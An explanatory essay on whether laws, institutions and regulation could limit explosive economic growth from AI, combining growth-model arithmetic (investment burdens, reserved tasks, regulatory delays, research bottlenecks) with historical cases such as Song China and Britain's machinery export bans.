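# Whether institutions and regulation would limit explosive economic growth from AI

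## The question, and why institutions matter to it

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that the world economy grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times its recent pace. Several standard growth models give that result once AI can do nearly all the work that people do. Economic historians object that societies have often produced far less than their technology allowed, because their laws, property rules, organizations and customs stood in the way. Economists call these things institutions, and if they held growth back before, they might do so again with AI.

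*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, gives the most careful definition of explosive growth. It counts a year as explosive if real gross world product, the value of everything the world produces adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing against the earlier peak excludes years when output is only recovering from a disaster.

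Nothing close to this has ever happened. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* At that rate, income rises by about two-thirds in 25 years, compared with about 700-fold at 30% a year. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, though more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained one. According to Davidson, ten years at 30% would bring roughly as much technical progress as the last hundred years did.

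### People, ideas and AI labour

The case for taking 30% growth seriously starts with history. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. The usual explanation is a feedback between population and ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a field or an ox. When one farmer invents a better plough, everyone who copies it gets a bigger harvest, the bigger harvests feed more people, and some of those people have further ideas. Each round starts with a larger population, so the growth rate itself rises.

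The feedback depends on labour being an accumulable input, one that society can increase by reinvesting its output. For most of history it was, because more food supported more people. This stopped around 1880 in the leading economies, where families had fewer children as they grew richer. Output could still buy machines and pay for research, but more output no longer led to a larger population, and machines and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Ideas were also getting harder to find. Over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown only at a steady rate.

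AI could restore the broken link. If AI systems can replace people in both ordinary production and research, a firm can add workers by spending revenue on chips and electricity. More ideas would increase output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas. AI systems would also multiply much faster than people have. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a developer needs to train a system only once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows, choosing the best performer to copy. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100.

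Garfinkel (2020) questions the history behind this argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Garfinkel suspects that the population-and-ideas model overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was an abrupt change of phase rather than the late stretch of one smooth curve. David Roodman, who had fitted a smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BC, conceded part of this in the comments on that paper. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. Roodman added that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may be no better than verbal argument.

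This dispute affects how much of economic growth institutions can explain. Law and politics would explain little of it if growth had risen smoothly with population. But if growth jumped in one region after centuries in which large populations gained very little, something other than population size must have set it off.

### Large populations that did not take off

Song China (960–1279) is the example historians cite first. *The Needham Puzzle* (Lin 1995) reports that it had gunpowder, the compass, paper, printing and probably the highest crop yields in the world. In the late eleventh century, it produced five to six times as much iron per head as Europe. Figures reprinted by Lin put its population at about 121 million in 1109. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai 2025) reports that in the eleventh century the region around the capital, Kaifeng, had more than twice Britain's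 output per person.

China then stalled. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that its total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rose under the Northern Song and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1911). The population passed 400 million over the same centuries. The lasting gap with northwest Europe opened around 1700. Population size cannot explain why the largest pool of potential inventors on earth fell behind much smaller ones. One region's decline does not refute the population feedback, though, if the feedback describes the world as a whole, where ideas travel.

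The economic historian Douglass North thought that institutions, which he defined as "the rules of the game in a society", could explain why some economies grow and others don't. He and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that innovation, education and economies of scale "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Citing inventions as the cause doesn't explain why people in one place invented and invested while people elsewhere did not. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) develops this argument. Growth needs secure property rights for a broad part of society, because few people will build a mill if the king is likely to seize it. A king with unchecked power cannot provide that security even if he wants to, because nothing makes him keep his promise once he runs short of money. Property rights therefore depend on political institutions,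 that is, on who holds power and what restrains them.

Their evidence comes from places where institutions changed while other conditions stayed as similar as possible. North and South Korea had about the same income per person when they separated, but by 2000 the South had $16,100 and the North $1,000. Among former European colonies, the places with the densest populations in 1500 tend to be poorer today, which Acemoglu and colleagues trace to the institutions that colonizers imposed. This second finding is a problem for the view that population alone drives growth. Such evidence shows the direction of institutions' effect on income but does not give a reliable estimate of its size. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the three economists' prize, accepts institutions as the key mechanism but says that their exact effect on income is hard to quantify.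 The Korean comparison therefore cannot show how many percentage points a given law would take off a 30% growth rate.

Song China fits the property-rights account less well than its fame suggests. By 300 BC, Lin notes, most Chinese land was in private hands, labour moved fairly freely and markets worked. The historian Mark Elvin blamed population instead, arguing that with so many people on so little land, labour was cheap and nobody needed machines to save it. Lin rejects this too, because land per person was about 50% higher at the end of the fourteenth century than at the end of the eleventh, yet labour-saving inventions had slowed. Lin instead attributes the slowdown to how people invented. As long as farmers and artisans invented by trial and error, a large population was an advantage. From the seventeenth century Europeans invented by experiment guided by science, and China did not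 make the change. If Lin is right, the Chinese case is weaker evidence about AI than its frequent use implies, since AI researchers would have modern science from the start.

The explanations of growth by population and by institutions are compatible. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones (not the Jones who reviewed Davidson) combines them in one model. People in the model divide their time between producing goods and looking for ideas, and they spend more time on ideas when society pays inventors a larger share of output. The flow of new ideas therefore depends on both the number of people and the size of that share, and it is slow if either is very small. Jones finds that the rise in the inventors' share contributed more to modern growth than any other single factor. On this view, institutions determine how much a society benefits from having a large population.

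### What could hold AI back, and how far

Applied to AI, the objection covers three kinds of limit, of which regulation is the most visible. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine governments restricting large training runs, barring AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervises it, or interpreting intellectual property law so broadly that developers lose much of their training data. A rule that requires a human at one step can slow down more than that step, because all the automated work around it has to wait for the human.

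Organizations can be slow to change even when no law requires them to be. Benjamin Jones observes that doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require enormous amounts of new equipment and infrastructure, and would leave behind defunct businesses and displaced workers. Owners of airliners and pilots would not welcome an innovation that made their planes and skills worthless. Governments would be unlikely to dismiss nearly all of their unionized staff. Jones adds that most people live in countries that have not managed to deploy existing technology, and consume a fifth to a twentieth, or even a hundredth, of what people in countries at the technological frontier do.

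The remaining limit is unsettled ownership. Investors will spend less on chips if the law leaves it unclear who owns what an AI system invents or makes, or if competitors can take the results without paying.

People who stand to lose from explosive growth may resist it even if it would produce enough wealth to compensate them all. Acemoglu and colleagues explain why deals to compensate losers tend to fail. Those who hold power after a reform cannot bind themselves to keep paying, and the people who stand to lose know this, so they fight the reform even when it would make the country as a whole richer. A radiologist or a civil servant offered a share of future AI profits would have the same reason to doubt the offer.

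Any of these limits might have one of three effects. A delay means that fast growth comes later but at full speed. A slowdown means that it comes at a lower rate. A ceiling means that it never comes. The differences are very large. Suppose that AI would allow 30% growth for twenty years, against 3% without it:

| What the limit does | World output after 20 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
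| Nothing: 30% a year throughout | about 190 |
| Delay: ten years at 3%, then ten at 30% | about 18 |
| Slowdown: 10% a year throughout | nearly 7 |
| Ceiling: 3% a year throughout | under 2 |

The delay in this example leaves world output in the twentieth year at a tenth of its potential, but explosive growth still happens. The slowdown, by contrast, prevents explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it, though the world economy has never grown by anything like 10% a year for two decades.

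A slowdown matters most if AI brings a level effect, a one-time rise in output with no lasting rise in the growth rate. A tenfold rise is explosive if it takes less than about nine years, but spread evenly over twenty years it comes to 12% a year, which is below the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays could spread out a one-time gain like this. So in some cases institutions could prevent explosive growth by slowing the change without stopping it.

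A true ceiling is much harder to maintain. The definition concerns world output, and a limit that binds in one country may have no effect in a neighboring one, as the two Koreas show. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, but acknowledge that it may cause a delay. Davidson, replying to Benjamin Jones, agreed that political resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but doubted that it could prevent it permanently if even one region let AI automate its economy.

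### Why the history may not carry over

The inventors in Charles Jones's model can always do other work, and they invent only when it pays. An AI system needs hardware and power, but its owner assigns its work, and as far as anyone knows it does not need a share of the proceeds to keep working. A society that rewarded inventors badly would lose most of its human inventors to other occupations, but it might lose few of its artificial ones. A developer can also copy a trained system outright, whereas a Song ironmaster had to train apprentices one at a time, over years.

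This moves the problem of incentives to the owners of data centres, who must expect a return before they invest. An owner who fears confiscation has the same reason not to invest as a medieval landowner had. Because there are far fewer of these owners than there were farmers and artisans, a government may find them easier to reassure, and probably also easier to tax or stop.

The richest economies already protect property fairly well and restrain their rulers, so the argument that predatory rulers hold back growth does not apply to them. Institutions would limit explosive growth there only if rules that suited an economy of human workers suited one of AI workers badly. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, because they argue that the same institutions can help growth under one technology and harm it under another. They also argue that new technology can shift political power and, through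 it, institutions. AI might therefore weaken the groups that want to restrict it, or alarm them into acting sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional accounts of growth, and accept that these should lower anyone's confidence that more labour alone will bring explosive growth. They still find the basic argument persuasive, even if the population feedback explains past growth poorly, because the argument depends on what happens once output can buy labour. They seem right about the supply of labour, but the growth models mostly leave out whether governments and firms will let that labour do the work.

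## What growth models say about an institutional limit

Most growth models of AI contain no governments, permits or professional licences, but adding them takes little mathematics. The effect on growth depends on what the institution limits. A burden that uses up a share of all investment limits growth much less than a law that reserves some work for people. A rule that makes every new product wait for approval can have almost no effect on growth or a very large one.

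### A constant burden on investment

Erdil and Besiroglu base their main argument on a model in which, once AI can replace workers, output depends on only two things:

Y = A K^β

Y is output. K is the stock of capital, which now includes the chips that run AI workers, and A is total factor productivity. The exponent β measures how far extra capital goes. If β is 1, twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, and if β is lower they produce less than that. Research raises A, with diminishing returns:

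growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

Here ∝ means "is proportional to" and R is research spending. A higher φ means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as technology advances. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio λ/φ. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32, taken from work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, permanently doubling research spending would eventually raise productivity by about a quarter.

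Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research. Output then rises by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32). If that exponent is above 1, output more than doubles, the next round of investment is more than twice as large, and growth speeds up. The general condition is λ/φ + β > 1, so growth accelerates if β exceeds 0.68. Many economists would put β at 1, well above that threshold, on the grounds that a firm can always build an exact copy of an existing factory.

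When the condition holds, the model comes down to a single equation for the yearly increase in output:

dY/dt = τ Y^c, with c > 1

In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest derivation, the share of output that society invests is a constant multiplier. Here τ is the share of investment that institutions allow, in units that make the other constants equal to 1. Taxes, refused permits and lawsuits all lower τ.

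The growth rate is τY^(c−1), which rises with output. Solving the equation gives a date at which output becomes infinite, and the time until that date is proportional to 1/τ. No real economy will reach infinite output, so the model must fail by then, but growth passes 30% well before that date. If institutions halve τ, growth halves at every level of output and the economy takes twice as long to reach any given level, but its growth still accelerates.

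An example gives a sense of the size. With β and λ both equal to 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula puts c at about 1.25. Take two economies with the same starting income, one of which loses half its investment to institutional burdens:

| | No burden | Half of investment blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 10% | 5% |
| Output reaches 81 times its starting level | after 27 years | after 53 years |
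| Growth reaches 30% | after 27 years | after 67 years |
| Output when growth reaches 30% | 81 times the start | about 1,300 times the start |
| Output becomes infinite in the model | after 40 years | after 80 years |

The burden more than doubles the wait for explosive growth, because the burdened economy has to become far richer before it grows equally fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the earth's land and energy would allow output to rise at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. The unburdened economy reaches 30% growth within that range, but the burdened one does not. So a burden that only delays explosive growth in the model could prevent it on a finite planet, unless efficiency improved a great deal. The numbers are sensitive to c, however. At c = 1.5, the burdened economy would need to become only 36 times richer.

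In the model, acceleration stops only if the burden tightens as the economy grows. The tightening can be slow. At c = 1.25, the growth rate stays constant if τ halves every time output rises sixteenfold. This might happen unintentionally in a country where objections, lawsuits and licensing rules multiplied along with the disruption. But the tightening would have to continue indefinitely, while the reward for removing the burden kept growing.

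All of this depends on increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu also present a simpler model in which technology does not improve and growth comes only from building more machines and more AI workers. If an AI worker costs $15,000 to build and society saves a fifth of its output, that economy grows at about 30% a year without accelerating. Growth is proportional to investment, so a constant institutional burden that blocked half of investment would hold growth to about 15%, too slow to count as explosive. But if hardware costs kept halving every two and a half years, the trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, growth would return to 30% in under four years.

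### Work that the law reserves for people

Some laws make human labour necessary as well as reducing investment. If only a licensed person may sign a prescription, medicine needs human labour however many AI systems the economy builds. In the first model, such a law lowers β, the exponent on the inputs that investment can increase. If the work reserved for people always earned the same share of income, any share above 32% would bring β below 0.68 and end the acceleration. Labour earns about 60% of US income today, so the law would have to protect roughly half of the work people now do.

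Smaller protected shares also matter, because different kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other. Ten times as many diagnoses are of little use if the number of operations stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu capture this in a model of many tasks, where f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply and ρ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Because f covers any obstacle to automation, it can represent the share of tasks that only people may legally do.

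When ρ is negative, the reserved tasks hold back everything else. Even unlimited AI on all the other tasks then multiplies output only by

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = −1, this is 1/f². One factor of 1/f comes from the abundance of what AI produces. The other comes from people moving from automated jobs to the reserved ones, which multiplies the number of workers there by 1/f. Output can therefore rise 100-fold if 10% of tasks are reserved, and 16-fold if 25% are.

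Licensing often stops workers from moving into the reserved tasks. A translator who loses work to AI, for example, cannot quickly become a doctor. If nobody can move, the factor becomes f^(1/ρ), or 1/f when ρ = −1, and the rises shrink to 10-fold and 4-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu give this version for services that customers want from a human, but it applies equally well to a closed profession.

These are all level effects. Once AI has taken over everything the law allows, growth depends on A alone, and research at a ratio of 0.32 is too weak to make growth accelerate by itself. How fast the economy grows on the way depends on how long the change takes. The table gives average growth and, in brackets, growth in the final year if AI takes over an equal number of tasks every year:

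| Tasks reserved | Can people move into them? | Total rise | Over 15 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 100-fold | 36% (156%) | 10% (39%) |
| 10% | No | 10-fold | 17% (60%) | 5% (18%) |
| 25% | Yes | 16-fold | 20% (44%) | 6% (12%) |
| 25% | No | 4-fold | 10% (20%) | 3% (6%) |

Growth comes late in each case because the last bottlenecks disappear only when AI takes over the last tasks, a pattern that Erdil and Besiroglu also find. Average growth rates can therefore be misleading. The 16-fold rise over 15 years averages about 20% a year, but growth is explosive in the last three years. Over 50 years, the same rise averages under 6% a year, and annual growth never comes near 30%.

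A law that reserved a tenth of tasks for humans would limit growth only weakly unless the transition was also slow and the professions were closed. Reserving a quarter of tasks in closed professions would keep growth below 30% even if AI transformed the rest of the economy within 15 years.

The figures assume unlimited AI input on every task that the law leaves open to AI, so they overstate growth in the final years. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only about ten times the present input to each task, output could rise only about tenfold, even if AI did every task. In 2023, they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

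The result also depends on ρ. A value of −1 is near the pessimistic end of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu take from statistical studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, and they consider values below −2 implausible. At −2, reserving a quarter of tasks would allow an 8-fold rise with free movement and a 2-fold rise without it. In discussing AI that is too unreliable to work without human supervision, they accept that leaving a quarter of tasks to people at ρ = −2 could plausibly block explosive growth. The arithmetic is the same if the AI is perfectly reliable but the law requires supervision.

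### Rules that make each generation wait

A long regulatory review can delay growth without slowing it. If a regulator takes ten years to review each product but reviews many at the same time, every product arrives ten years late, but products keep arriving at the same rate as before.

The effect is much larger when each generation has to be in use before developers can design the next, because the waits add up. If each generation doubles performance and needs ten years of review, performance in that sector grows by at most about 7% a year, however quickly AI does the design work. Cutting the review to two years would raise that limit to about 41%.

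Developers would probably respond by combining improvements into fewer, larger generations. If each generation improved performance tenfold, growth would be 26% a year even with a ten-year review. How far developers could take this depends on how much they can learn from simulations and laboratory work before real users try the product.

Construction delays are less serious. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth in their simpler model falls only slightly when investments take a few years to become productive capital. A company can start its second data centre before finishing the first, but a developer who needs ten years of results from real use cannot start early.

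### Bottlenecks in research

In 2018 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which growth can stay modest even when AI does nearly everything. The model builds on William Baumol's observation that the slowly improving parts of an economy take up a growing share of its spending. The same reasoning applies to research, which may also contain steps that machines cannot do or are not legally allowed to do.

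The economist Matt Clancy explained the model in *The Great Inflection?*, his published 2023 debate with Besiroglu. In his example, inventing new technology requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped, and each task needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. This offsets the rising need for hours, and the economy grows at a steady 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task. Slow adoption in laboratories would work against such a speed-up, and a legal requirement that a human perform even one task would rule out full automation.

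Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks reduce but do not eliminate the value of extra AI workers. With 75% of tasks automated, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but it could build the chips to run them. Bottlenecks would block explosive growth only if AI could never do a large share of tasks, perhaps 25% or more, or if the transition lasted about a century.

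Clancy answered that all of this had been true before. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, people moved to other jobs, the reward for automating the remaining work kept rising, and US growth stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu thought the earlier machines had little effect on growth because each automated a small piece of production and required costly changes to everything around it, while AI that could do whatever a person does might take over many tasks at once with far less reorganization. They therefore disagreed partly about how much organizations would have to change, which neither side's model included.

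Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Both assumed AI that could do the great majority of human work, and they defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson had earlier estimated a 30% chance this century, also assuming sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu called anything below 20% unreasonably low for AI that can do most or all tasks.

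Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit the bottleneck idea to data from key sectors of the US economy. They found that the productivity of capital in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to a seminar summary (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

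Even so, they think "weak links", their term for bottleneck tasks, will restrain growth for a long time. The formula for closed professions shows why, since at ρ = −1 unlimited output from a sector that does 2% of an economy's work makes the economy only about 2% richer. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

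Dominic Coey's essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as a good example of this disconnect. It cites the paper's projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may become detectable some time after 2100, whereas many AI researchers expect large effects within years. Coey attributes most of the gap to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

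A second critic disagrees with Jones about timing and about how much growth is constrained. In the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, where everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

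Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, has moved in the opposite direction from Jones and Tonetti. It added investor uncertainty and obstacles to changing jobs to its own model of AI and growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than the group had previously thought. It also warns that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks to lower a model's growth forecast may be building in the answer they want. The warning applies to institutional limits too, because a modeller who chooses f or τ freely can produce almost any growth rate. Those values have to come from evidence about actual laws and organizations.

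### Institutions inside the productivity term

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes a more basic objection, about what A means. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, he points out that A covers everything besides labour and capital, including courts, property rights and competent administration as well as inventions. Hammond notes that migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40% or more of the wage gap with people born there. Their skills have not changed, so much of the difference must lie in the technology and institutions around them. More AI researchers would improve the technology in A but might not improve the institutions.

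This changes the model less than it seems to. Suppose that A = T × Q, where T is technology and Q is the quality of institutions. If Q stays constant, it only multiplies output, much as τ does, and growth still accelerates. Hammond's objection is stronger if Q falls as growth rises, and he finds it hard to imagine today's institutions surviving even a fraction of the pace that the models predict. Erdil and Besiroglu offer China's decades of growth at about 10% a year as a precedent, but Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. In his view, anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is implicitly predicting massive violations of property rights and regime change.

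Hammond does not estimate how fast institutions would deteriorate, so his argument gives a reason for doubt but not a growth rate. He expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He also doubts that the 0.32 would hold as AI researchers multiplied. If returns to research fell towards zero, growth would accelerate only if β exceeded 1, which even an exact copy of every factory could not achieve.

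### Forecasts for the next ten to fifteen years

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Moll and Imas, is the most direct recent case against fast growth. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. In a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers, growth explodes because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

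One way to assess a growth forecast is to estimate how rich a country will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. At 30% a year, a country would become about 51 times as rich. Few people who say they expect 30% growth would, if asked, say they expect a 51-fold increase in 15 years.

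Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs all of the following to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and do not shift their spending to goods that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
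- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

Law, which is not itself on this list, would act mainly through the first condition, by slowing automation or confining it to some sectors, and through the second, by keeping human workers in services that people continue to buy.

The five conditions for fast growth are probably not independent. If they were, and each had a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu make the general point that multiplying separate probabilities overstates the obstacles, because AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck is more likely to get around the others. A condition may also fail only partly, which would lower growth without returning it to 2%.

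In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll agreed to pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, in any quarter through 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year earlier. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill if he thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%, and for Moll if he thinks it is below. Growth of 15% in one country for one year would still fall far short of explosive growth in the world economy.

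Both sides can find something in a set of scenarios that the AI developer Anthropic published the same month as Moll and Imas's article. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy up to 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
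| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Growth of US output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. AI could raise growth more than this scenario shows, because the model leaves out advances in robotics and any feedback from AI research to further automation. Korinek and colleagues say the model cannot generate the runaway growth found in some other models.

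Adoption enters through the second row, the diffusion share, which starts at 10% in mid-2026, based on business surveys. Its values for 2030 are assumptions. The model does not represent firms' decisions about whether to adopt AI or governments' decisions about whether to allow it. The paper lists political economy among its omissions, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) quotes a notice on the accompanying online tool that it "leaves out policy responses". A law or habit that keeps people from using AI can therefore appear in the model only as a lower diffusion share.

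In their approximate formula, the gain in total factor productivity is about 0.6 times the product of the first three rows, with the third row measured in logarithms. For the extreme scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14% by 2030. If AI were just as capable but slow adoption kept its use at the level of the modest scenario, the gain would fall by about two-thirds, to about 5%, which is not far above the 3% of the substantial scenario.

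Limits on construction could also reduce AI's effect on output. In the main version of the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. The figure falls to 21% if the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, and rises to 43% if investors supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly responsive supply because companies finance computing hardware on world markets and build it in a year or two. Where permits for power lines and data centres take longer than that, the lower figure may be more accurate.

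## Historical cases of restricted technologies and rapid reform

A growth model can show how an institutional limit affects output, but the modeler has to choose how strong the limit is. Evidence of how strong such limits have been in practice comes from technologies that governments, guilds or crowds tried to hold back, and from countries that removed old limits quickly.

### Britain's export bans

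Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Parliament banned the export of stocking-making machines in the 1690s. In 1719 it outlawed the recruiting of skilled workers for jobs abroad, after the financier John Law had engaged 200 to 300 people, counting wives and apprentices, to work in France. Further acts up to the 1780s covered textile machinery and metalworking tools. According to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon 2023), artisans who emigrated lost their nationality and property, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and an exporter of machinery risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the goods.

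The historian J. R. Harris thought these laws had some effect, because French agents in Britain worried about arrest and the authorities sometimes caught their recruits. But he also found about 1,000 skilled workers and factory owners who left Britain for France during the eighteenth century. The French king made one of them, John Holker, a nobleman for bringing over workers from Lancashire and introducing the spinning jenny and the water frame, the machines on which the British cotton industry grew.

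Officials tried hardest to enforce the restrictions during the wars with France, but at the ports they could rarely tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer, and fear of prosecution gave artisans who had left a good reason to stay abroad. Machines were smuggled out in pieces, under false names, or in packages that fishermen carried across from Rye. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), Jeremy used the records of the Board of Trade, which administered the policy, to show that it grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. By about 1807 the Board had largely given up trying to enforce it.

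Parliament legalized the emigration of artisans in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery, and let the Board of Trade license exceptions. Bensimon counts 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843, and the Board refused only a tenth of them. The rules also allowed the export of "tools", some of which were machines for making other machines. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, Emerson Tennent, the member of Parliament for Belfast, complained that "tools" included a machine that made the wire brushes for preparing cotton and was so automatic that one boy could watch two or three. Another speaker described an exporter who told the licensing office that he did not mind whether it granted his licence, because his machine would leave the country within 24 hours either way.

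The extra cost of smuggling gives a rough measure of how strong the ban was. British machine-makers, who wanted the ban repealed, put the average premium for smuggling out all the machinery of a cotton mill at 25%. Tennent, who was undecided about repeal, said foreign buyers paid 50% to 75% extra. At a premium of 50%, a French mill owner got two-thirds as many machines for the same money. In the growth model with a constant burden on investment, a loss of that size slows growth by a third, but growth still accelerates.

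The effect on the price of cloth was much smaller. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, introduced the repeal bill in 1843. He cited an estimate from supporters of the ban that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. At that share, even a 50% premium on machinery would have raised the cost of the goods by only about 2.5%. Gladstone said foreigners no longer depended on smuggling, because they could buy equally good machines on the Continent for 20% to 30% more than the British price. Belgium's machinery exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, had created the leading Belgian firm. Parliament repealed the ban in the summer of 1843.

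Erdil and Besiroglu use the episode as their main precedent for AI, and conclude from Jeremy's work that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. There is very good evidence that England failed to prevent the spread, but less evidence on whether it delayed it. Bensimon puts British iron-making about 35 years ahead of French in 1817. Two decades of war explain part of that gap, and so does the difficulty of learning the craft. The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud brought in some fifty British workers from 1820, when it was still a crime for them to emigrate. He later told a government inquiry that the French adults he had put to the same work used more fuel and wasted more iron, and that only their children would become as good as the English. A craft that people had to learn from childhood would have spread slowly even without a law against emigration. No one seems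 to have worked out how many years the law added.

The bans also differ from most proposals to regulate AI because they restricted exports of machines but let British mills use as many as they liked. Parliament had full power over British exporters but none over foreign buyers, who stood to gain an industry and could count on their own governments' help. So the case is evidence about whether one country can keep a technology from others, but it doesn't show whether a country can restrict a technology at home.

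The second task may be easier. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 10 August 1843, Gladstone said that a ban on exports is harder to enforce than a ban on imports, because officers can still seize a forbidden import after it has passed through customs. An opponent answered that the state could require machine-makers to submit a list of every machine they built. A hospital that used AI without the required licence would be like the holder of a smuggled import, because inspectors would know where to find it.

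### Guilds and machine-breakers

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation, that before the nineteenth century powerful guilds fought inventions that threatened their members' work, and that rulers who feared unrest usually sided with the guilds. Many European cities banned automatic looms for this reason in the seventeenth century, according to an essay published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. A review of Frey's book, FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, reports that average incomes in Spain hardly rose between the first century and the eighteenth. Frey considers resistance to technology an important cause of that stagnation, among many others.

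If Frey is right, this resistance to machines is the closest thing in history to an institutional ceiling on growth. It lasted for centuries because the people who could block a machine were nearby and the gain from any single machine was modest. A ruler who allowed a better loom might enrich a few merchants but risked losing the city to a riot.

Outside competition weakened the guilds. In late seventeenth-century Lille, in northern France, the textile guilds relaxed their training rules when non-guild weavers in the Flemish countryside began to undersell them and threatened their market. In the west of England, resistance to the scribbling machine, used in preparing wool, ended in 1795 during a trade boom, when there was enough work to go round. VoxEU describes both cases.

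In *The Technology Trap*, Frey credits British governments with being the first to side with inventors against rioting workers. The strength of the workers' case had little to do with this decision. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, lacked the political power to stop mechanization, according to a review of the book in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, and the government wanted Britain to dominate world trade.

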